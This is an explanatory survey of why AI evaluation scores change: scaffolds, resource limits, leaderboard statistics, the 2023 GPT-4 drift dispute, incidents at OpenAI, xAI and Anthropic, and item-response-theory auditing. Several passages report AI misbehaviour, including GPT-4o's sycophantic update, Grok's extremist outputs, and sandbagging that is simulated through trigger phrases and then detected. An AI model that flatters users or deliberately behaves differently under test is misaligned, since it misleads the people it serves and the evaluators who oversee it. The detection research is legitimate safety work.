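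In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. The effect of a resource limit therefore depends on how a model approaches the task, and more memory could reverse the ranking of two models that differ mainly in their first step.

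The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. It varied in size between Anthropic's models, though not in direction. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations match. Three points is a sensible minimum for agent coding tests, but the figure comes from one company's experiments on two test sets and isn't a margin of error for safety tests in general.

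Technical trouble can also change which items count. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

The developers of Terminal-Bench have since acted on these findings, releasing a version with 28 corrected tasks in May 2026 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The largest gains came on tasks that had drifted since their release, had mismatched resources or were badly specified. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the method for calibrating the new version's resources to Gian Segato, who wrote up Anthropic's experiment.

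### What a parallel run can establish, and when it is too late

A parallel run shows how a change of setup affects particular models on particular items. The conclusion is very secure if the evaluator has downloaded the weights, because they can confirm that both runs used the same file. If only the developer hosts the model, the evaluator has to trust that nothing behind the service changed between runs. METR's Vivaria horizons match its earlier published estimates for four of the five models, so METR apparently reused those runs and made the Inspect runs later. Any change to the developers' serving software or filters between the two sets of runs would look like an effect of the framework. Alternating the two setups over the same few days would largely remove this doubt.

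The result also may not hold for a model that wasn't tested. On METR's old tasks, changing the framework shifted horizons by between −35% and +34%, so these results give no single factor for converting a Vivaria score to an Inspect score. An evaluator who had tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have concluded that the framework hardly mattered, which was not true for GPT-4o.

This becomes a serious problem once a developer retires a model. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. Both calculations use the same earliest points, which strongly influence a long trend, so the agreement is only partly reassuring.

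METR preserved part of the comparison for o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 by running them on the new tasks in Vivaria before their developers withdrew them. METR's list of results shows a 35% fall for a GPT-4 version from that month. If this is the same version, the framework can't have caused the fall, which leaves the change in tasks and noise as possible causes. There is no similar evidence to rule out the framework for the November 2023 version, whose result fell by 57%.

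The old setup can disappear too. A parallel run needs a working copy of the old framework, prompts and tasks, and Terminal-Bench's repairs show that tasks can change even if nobody edits them. It is therefore safest to make the comparison while both setups still work and before the old model's shutdown date. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, adding some that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any model retired before then has no score on the new collection.

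## What leaderboard data show about scaffolds

Researchers who can't afford parallel runs can use public leaderboards, where many models have results in more than one scaffold. They can then use regression to estimate how much the scores vary with the model and how much with the scaffold. However, people chose which combinations to run based on what they could afford and wanted to try, not as part of a planned experiment, and regression can't fully correct for that.

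### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of this evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe software they built to run any agent on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Only two of these benchmarks already had results for at least four of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They ran nine models for a total of 21,730 task attempts, which cost about $40,000.

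Most benchmarks on HAL have a specialist scaffold, designed for the benchmark's tasks. The team also built a generalist scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. On a web-browsing benchmark with two specialist scaffolds, Claude models did better in one and OpenAI's models in the other. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer-service scaffold after they searched the logs and found that its prompt contained examples from the test.

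### A regression on price and performance

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in performance. They first converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

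Their baseline regression predicts this value from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost. Together, these explain about 52% of the variance after adjusting for the number of predictors (adjusted R² = 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then added indicators for each model and, separately, for each scaffold. The scaffold indicators raised the adjusted R² more than the model indicators did. Adding both sets in sequence gave similar results in either order.

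Because cost is held constant, this finding is about value for money rather than scores. On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, runs with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $332 to $510, while those with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $7 to $12. If expensive models also tend to be stronger, cost accounts for part of their advantage in the baseline, before the model indicators are added. Scaffolds also affect cost, so the baseline includes some of their effect too, but not necessarily the same amount.

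The regression can also fit the data more flexibly through scaffolds than through models. Most specialist scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so each one's coefficient only has to fit scores on that benchmark. A model has one coefficient for all benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, its coefficient reflects the average, and the differences from that average count as unexplained variation.

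Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on using the generalist scaffold as the baseline. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better compared with one that had no tools. When a model had been run both with high reasoning effort and with no specified effort, they kept the run with the higher score, so some differences between scaffolds may include a difference in effort. The runs also weren't chosen at random. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, and HAL's Claude Code results cover only Claude models.

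### Changes in ranking

The analysis is more convincing on whether scaffolds affect all models alike, because it compares the same models in two scaffolds. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.17 on GAIA. A randomly chosen pair of models therefore had about a 58% chance of keeping its order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Some of this reshuffling must be noise, since HAL has only one run for most combinations of model and scaffold.

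In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of HAL results, covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. They modelled success on each task and did not hold cost constant. They found a roughly 50% chance that models vary more than scaffolds, so the finding that scaffolds matter more depends on how one analyses the leaderboard.

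The data are too limited to settle the question. Six of the nine benchmarks have only two scaffolds, and on one programming benchmark, only one model ran in both. Hardy and colleagues found that HAL ranks complete combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with generalizability coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models alone, the coefficients range from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most about 0.10. A company can therefore use such a leaderboard to choose among the listed combinations, but it often cannot use one to decide which model is better in general.

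### Models that appear in only one scaffold

Regression can't separate a model from a scaffold if the two only ever appear together. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, shows how much this matters on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, where 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Bulut's statistical model has the form:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

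The pair effect is the variation that the separate model and scaffold effects don't explain, including interaction, noise and unrecorded differences between versions. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the way the variation is split between these effects depends mostly on the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on runs where every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. Bulut also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives each effect's share of the variance in ability.

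| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's share on SWE-bench drops from 38% to 14% in the crossed runs, but there are so few of these runs that the interval extends from 2% to 39%. Bulut stresses that none of these effects is causal, because submitting teams choose their models and scaffolds together. For example, a developer might save its best scaffold for its best model.

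Errors in result files can also look like interactions. Two of the original 168 SWE-bench runs had broken result files, one of which marked every task as a failure. Including these two runs would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold.

The shares also depend on which models are in the data. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%, so it isn't surprising that the model matters most. If the models' effects were half as spread out, as they might be across a few neighbouring releases, their variance would fall to a quarter. The scaffold's share in the crossed runs would then rise from 14% to about 36%, even if each scaffold's effect stayed the same. A small scaffold share across three years of models is therefore not evidence that a scaffold change contributed little to the difference between two successive releases.

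Small crossed experiments avoid the confounding but are noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 26.7 points, and one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. But each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so GPT-4o's swing was four tasks, and the gap between the Claude models grew from one task to three.

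### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

The best-known scaffold effect on HAL concerns Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2025, the HAL team reported that the model had solved 42.2% of CORE-Bench Hard, or 19 of 45 tasks, with the specialist scaffold CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it solved 77.8%, or 35 tasks. Carlini also reported errors in the grading. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor of the HAL team wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the team had checked the answers from the Claude Code run by hand, marked eight affected tasks as correct, and removed a ninth because its data set was no longer online. This raised the score to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks.

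The total is 42, but 35 plus 8 is 43. The figures are consistent if the original 35 successes included either the removed task or one of the eight.

The score rose by 53.2 points with no change of model. The change of scaffold came first and added 35.6 points, and the corrections then added 17.7, so they account for about two thirds and one third of the rise. Calculating the shares in the other order would require a corrected score for the CORE-Agent run, which Kapoor's post doesn't give. That score would be at most 61.4% (27 of 44 tasks), if all eight corrections turned failures into successes there too, and at least 40.9% (18 tasks), if none did and the removed task had counted as a success. Under the corrected grading, the scaffold would therefore contribute between 34 and 55 points, which is most of the rise in either order, as long as no other tasks were faulty.

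The same change of scaffold affected the other Claude models differently. The table uses the original grading and, for CORE-Agent, each model's best run.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

With one run of 45 tasks in each scaffold, the interval around each difference is about ±20 points, so only the gain for Opus 4.5 clearly exceeds the noise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the rankings in the two scaffolds are negatively correlated. For these four models, τ is −0.33, but random orderings would produce a value at least that low 37.5% of the time. Hardy and colleagues found that, across all the models tested on CORE-Bench Hard, rankings were more consistent between scaffolds than on any other HAL benchmark.

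Kapoor offered two possible explanations for the large gain. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Later results complicate both explanations. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts to the answers in 20. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. On this version, Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks in Claude Code and 32 in CORE-Agent, a gap of 7.7 percentage points, which is well within the noise. Opus 4.6 solved 36 in Claude Code and all 39 in CORE-Agent.

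The 36-point gain therefore doesn't carry over to the corrected benchmark. Some of it may have come from faulty tasks that penalised CORE-Agent, and scores near 100% leave less room for a gap. But the two scaffolds ran with different settings in the later comparison. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Claude Code had 45 minutes, and five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. The Claude models used reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

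The scaffold still had a very large effect on another company's model, GPT-5.4, which solved 37 of the 39 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of CORE-Agent's disadvantage to how models worked in it. GPT-5.4 took answers from images of figures in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex runs. When agents did this as a fallback after giving up on the paper's code, they were right only about half the time. The version of a scaffold can matter too. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one.

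### Why some studies find large effects and others small ones

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do. METR found no detectable advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's own scaffolds, and in Gringras's safety experiment scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

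METR and the HAL team both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but they compared Claude Code with different alternatives. METR used whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better, while HAL used a scaffold that may have suited it badly. Claude Code could therefore show a large gain over HAL's scaffold and no detectable gain over METR's. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares coding scaffolds directly and finds that only the largest gap between any two was distinguishable from zero. In both models tested, however, the typical kinds of failure still depended on the scaffold.

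How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. A web agent can't work without the browser its scaffold provides. Gringras's questions were short enough for a model to answer in a single call, so a scaffold could add less.

Cost affects only one of the three results. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. That is a large effect in their analysis, but it wouldn't change METR's time horizon as long as both scaffolds stayed within the token limit.

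The studies also measure the scaffold's effect in different ways. Each data point in the HAL regression is the score of a whole run. Gringras's 0.5% is a share of the variance in individual verdicts, which vary so widely that any scaffold's share looks small. METR's result is a comparison of two pairs of scaffolds, not a share of variance.

Scaffolds still look unimportant in the safety experiment after the verdicts are averaged, because their effects on different models cancel out. Gringras's sycophancy results include 20 scores, from five models in four setups. Differences between the models' averages account for 79% of the variance in those scores. Differences between the setups' averages account for only 0.5%, which happens to be the same figure as for individual verdicts. The remaining 20% is mostly interaction between model and setup, with a little noise.

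### Dangerous-capability thresholds and safe behaviour

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator has to consider the best scaffold an attacker might use. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 would have looked barely half as capable to someone who had tried only CORE-Agent. The confounding in leaderboard data matters little for this purpose, because a high score on sound tasks shows that the model and scaffold together can do them, regardless of how much the weights contributed. To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator should run the winning scaffold again.

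Leaderboard data can't show whether an older model would also have passed a threshold with a new scaffold. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code while Opus 4.1 lost nine, so adding the newer model's gain to the older model's score would have given an estimate that was far too high. The evaluator has to run the older model in the new scaffold. METR's reassuring result for its simple scaffolds doesn't extend to tests of biological or cyber capability, where other tools may matter more.

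HAL's accuracy scores are poor evidence about safe behaviour, because they record only whether the agent completed the task. Kapoor and colleagues note that a web agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks the user's credit card details. A scaffold that raises accuracy could therefore make harmful mistakes more or less common without the score showing it.

Gringras measured safe answers directly, so that experiment is more relevant to refusals, bias and sycophancy. But a developer who changed the scaffold between two releases can't dismiss a fall in one model's safety score because two of the scaffolds Gringras tested had small average effects.

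## Changes observed in deployed services

People who test a chatbot from outside the company often don't know which model and scaffold they are testing, information that a leaderboard entry includes. If they ask the same questions in March and in June, the company may have changed the weights, the system prompt, a filter or the serving software in between, and any of these changes can produce a different answer. Outside testers have somewhat more control through an API than through an app, because they can write their own system prompt and often request a dated version of the model.

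### The dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The researchers used OpenAI's API to ask the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that the grader accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

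The programming test had 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge. By June, GPT-4 had started to put three quote marks, which chat apps use to display text as code, before and after each program. The judge treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it, even if the code between them was correct.

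In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues checked this in a revision that October by removing everything except the code and resubmitting it.

| Model | Version | Accepted as written | Accepted with only the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 52% | 52% |
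| GPT-4 | June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 2% | 48% |

Stripping the replies before grading turned GPT-4's 42-point fall into an 18-point rise. It added 60 points to the June version's score and nothing to the March version's, a 60-point interaction between the model and the grading procedure. The rise amounts to only nine programs, which is near the limit of what chance could explain, so the data don't firmly show that GPT-4 got better at programming either.

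Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They interpreted this to mean that none of the four versions could do the task, and that the large fall in GPT-4's score came from a change in its usual guess.

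Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. That is a much smaller drop, but 84% is hard to square with a model that calls nearly everything prime. The choice of composites may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised test includes easier ones, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. (In the published transcript, the March version divides it by 3, gets exactly 1,441, adds "with a remainder" and concludes that the number is prime.)

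The revision puts more weight on whether GPT-4 follows instructions. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. Chen and colleagues argue, reasonably, that such lapses matter even when the answer is right, because they break software built on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the lapses harm users. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

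The remaining dispute was mostly over the word "worse". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behaviour, which developers often adjust afterwards with cheaper fine-tuning. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. The distinction is essential for tests of dangerous capability, where a formatting habit could make a model look harmless. Evidence that capability is unchanged is less reassuring about refusals, because a refusal rate measures behaviour.

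The study's safety results drew less attention. Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions and labelled every answer by hand, so a faulty matching rule can't have caused the change. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, it directly answered 78% in March and 31% in June. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had probably added a stronger "safety layer", but the answers aren't enough to tell whether that layer was in the weights or in a filter around them.

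Software that reads a model's output can also create a false improvement. On questions that require several searches, GPT-4's score inside an agent from the LangChain library rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't written it in the format the agent required, so the agent returned an error message. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the model had become much better at research.

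Measuring scores more often doesn't establish why they change. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to standard tests daily and monthly, but explicitly did not examine why they changed. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

### Incidents in which the company named a cause

Companies have since explained several sudden changes in their services. Their accounts make it possible to check the first explanations, including their own.

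| Service | First explanation | Cause the company later named | Evidence it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | System prompt | Changes in training | Account of the rollback |
| Grok, July 2025 | Too much compliance with users | Old instructions restored by a code update | The instructions it blamed |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | None | Three faults in serving software | Dates and affected models |
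| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Normal variation in feedback | Three changes to the product | Dates, versions and one test result |

**GPT-4o.** On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. An OpenAI employee soon wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found a fix. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the leaked prompts, in which the old one told the model to match the user's "vibe" and the new one told it to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause, even though the employee's statement and the change in the prompt had made it seem likely. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt since long before the update.

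OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It used the new prompt as a stopgap on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. A prompt change can therefore reduce a problem that came from the weights, so its success is poor evidence that the original prompt caused the problem.

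The rollback supports the claim that the new version caused the behaviour. The evidence that particular training changes were responsible is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated their effects. The company's tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Only some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

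Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as it had for an incident in February, but didn't say whether the same change explained Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

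On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The prompt was public by then, and PolitiFact pointed to a recent line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's later account that a code update had brought back outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. The company ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

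An ablation is the right experiment for this question, and only xAI could run it on the system as it was at the time. The company named the passages but did not publish the results, so nobody outside xAI can judge how much each passage contributed. The case also shows that a published prompt may not contain everything the model receives.

Published prompts are still valuable because outsiders can run experiments with them. The Decoder reports that *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to FlowingData (2025), the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by July 11, and the answers to about a third had moved to the left. If the same weights answered every time, the prompts caused these shifts, apart from noise. This method would not have detected the instructions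 introduced by the faulty update.

Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering when asked for its opinion, a fault that no line in its prompt explained. According to The Decoder, the official prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own and then looked for what its maker might think. The behaviour thus depended on both the weights and the search tool, and xAI responded by changing the prompt again.

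**Claude in 2025.** In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse, and some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic traced these problems to three faults in the software and hardware that served the models (its report is summarised in InfoQ, 2025). A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration corrupted the output of some chips, and a compiler bug affected how the software picked the next token. The faults overlapped in time and affected different models on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

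Such faults can also be hard to detect from a score. The routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If it lowered the success rate on those requests by 20 points, the average would have dropped by 3.2 points, which is within the noise in the difference between two separate 500-item runs with scores near 90%. At other times the effect would have been smaller. Anthropic could find the cause because it had records of which server handled which request. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, a claim that outsiders can't test from the answers alone.

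**Claude Code in 2026.** Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, so Claude lost the record of why it had started something and repeated itself. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20, and it reports that the API was unaffected.

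Anthropic added the length instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7. For a user who compared Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 a week earlier, both the model and the system prompt would have been different. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and tested both models. On one evaluation, the length instruction caused a 3% drop in both. The instruction could therefore have hurt users' results even if nothing was wrong with the new weights, and an outsider could not have told from the product's answers whether the prompt or the model was responsible.

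Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without noticing a problem. InfoQ (2026) says the faults were missed because the set of evaluations was narrow, one bug appeared only in certain sessions, and staff used different builds from the public. Meanwhile, a user named Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code after less research. InfoQ notes that her findings closely match the faults Anthropic described, although Anthropic didn't confirm every claim. Her records were good evidence that something had changed, but new model weights could equally have caused the reduced reasoning.

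### Detecting a change with item response theory

Outsiders need a systematic way to tell a real change from an unlucky batch of answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adapt one from educational testing. The team consists of two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and judges test-takers by which questions they got right, not only by how many. Here the test-takers are language models, and a correct answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal:

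probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability on the benchmark, and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. For a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

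The researchers collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, and used them to estimate each model's "ability" and the values for each item. "Ability" doesn't always mean safety in a broad sense. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another, so the researchers call the shared factor refusal strictness. Once the item values are known, an auditor can place a model on a benchmark's scale with a few dozen questions and test it again later to see if its position has changed.

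The ability-shift test uses 40 items to check whether a service's model has changed. It distinguished 99.5% of 8,911 model pairs on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it couldn't distinguish, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same developer, which are plausible candidates for a silent replacement. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate for unchanged services, and an auditor who checks all eight benchmarks has eight chances of a false alarm.

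A response fingerprint can distinguish models of equal ability. The auditor keeps a model's answers to 500 chosen items, asks the same items again later and counts how many verdicts differ. When the researchers collected new answers from 16 services, this method correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models. With so few cases, the true error rate could be from nearly zero to about a third. The method also correctly found no difference between two catalogue entries whose answers matched so closely that both appeared to run the same weights.

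The fingerprint works only if the auditor knows how often an unchanged service's verdicts differ between repeated runs. On one benchmark, graded by a trained classifier, they typically differed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, whose grader compares the wording of answers, the typical figure was 25%. One service's TruthfulQA verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Its behaviour had almost certainly changed, because repeated sampling of that service had produced a difference of only 2.0%, though 33.6% would be unremarkable for many services.

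The study's 10% false-alarm rate applies to another method, person-fit, which looks for improbable patterns such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The researchers used it to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test, and set the threshold to flag one in ten ordinary models. Person-fit caught 90% of runs in which a system prompt made the model extra cautious in one category of harm and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on, but only 35% of runs with extra caution throughout.

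None of these methods has been shown to distinguish a new model from a new system prompt, and the sandbagging runs suggest that the ability-shift test can't. Only the system prompt changed in those runs. When the prompt required caution on every item, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of passing a typical item from 50% to 84% if a is 1. The test flagged 84% of the runs with this prompt. If it flagged a commercial service, an auditor couldn't tell from that result whether the company had replaced the model or edited the system prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that their methods establish continuity of behaviour, not the identity of the weights.

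Fingerprints might work better if the auditor stored each model's answers under several system prompts and compared a changed service's answers with all of them. The study doesn't test this, and a hidden prompt unlike any of those used could still look like a new model.

### What observation can show without version logs

Repeated testing can establish that a service has changed, as long as the tester also measures how much results vary when the service stays the same. Chen and colleagues did this with a set of opinion questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June 2023 versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Frequent testing can narrow down when a change happened, but the date alone seldom identifies the cause, because companies often make several changes within a few weeks, as Anthropic did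 with Claude Code.

Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a change by comparing different ways of accessing the same model. If answers get worse in an app but not through the API, with the same dated version and reasoning effort, the app's prompt or scaffold is probably the cause. If they get worse on one hosting platform but not another, the most likely cause is the serving software. A decline everywhere is harder to interpret, since new weights, a shared filter or a shared serving fault could produce it.

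To establish what caused a change, investigators need a dated record of the weights, the full instructions the model received, the scaffold version, the sampling and effort settings, the filters, and the server that handled each request. They also need an experiment, such as restoring one old component while leaving the others unchanged. Companies hold most of these records and have so far mainly published conclusions drawn from them. Those conclusions deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, though the first statement from inside OpenAI about GPT-4o was wrong.

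Without the records, an observer who sees a service's safety score fall from 90% to 84% can report that the service now gives fewer safe answers to the test questions. The drop is enough reason for a customer to retest a product or switch to another, but it doesn't support a claim about the model's weights.

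## What developers and standards bodies report

Companies hold the records that outside observers need to explain why a score changed, and system cards are the obvious place to publish them. A card would have to identify both models, list the changes to the test, and give the old model's score on the new test. Anthropic and OpenAI do some of this in their 2026 cards, but unevenly.

### Two cards from September 2026

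In September, Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies have since released successors, with Anthropic announcing the 5.2 versions on November 9 and OpenAI publishing its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The table shows what a reader can learn from the September cards.

| | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
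|---|---|---|
| Scores for earlier models | Included, and different from those in older cards | Included, possibly for later versions of those models |
| What the developer tested | The final snapshot unless noted, with Fable or Mythos named in each section | The model without system-level safeguards for harmful requests, and with protections on for users under 18 |
| Grading | New criteria explained for influence operations | Criterion given for harmful requests, but no grader named with it |
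| Prompts and attempts | Effect of the claude.ai system prompt reported | Success in multi-turn jailbreak tests shown by number of attempts |
| Changes to the tests | "Routine evaluation updates", plus a note on the new influence test | A general warning, the names of two dropped tests, and a dated change log |

The scores for earlier models are the most useful of these disclosures because they let readers compare old and new models in one document. But "routine evaluation updates" could mean either that Anthropic ran the earlier models again or that it only regraded their stored answers. Regrading alone would not capture any effect of new prompts or serving software.

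Comparisons between companies are weaker because Anthropic generally takes the figures for other developers' models from those developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Unless a table marks which scores Anthropic measured, a gap between Claude and a competitor's model may partly reflect a difference in test setup.

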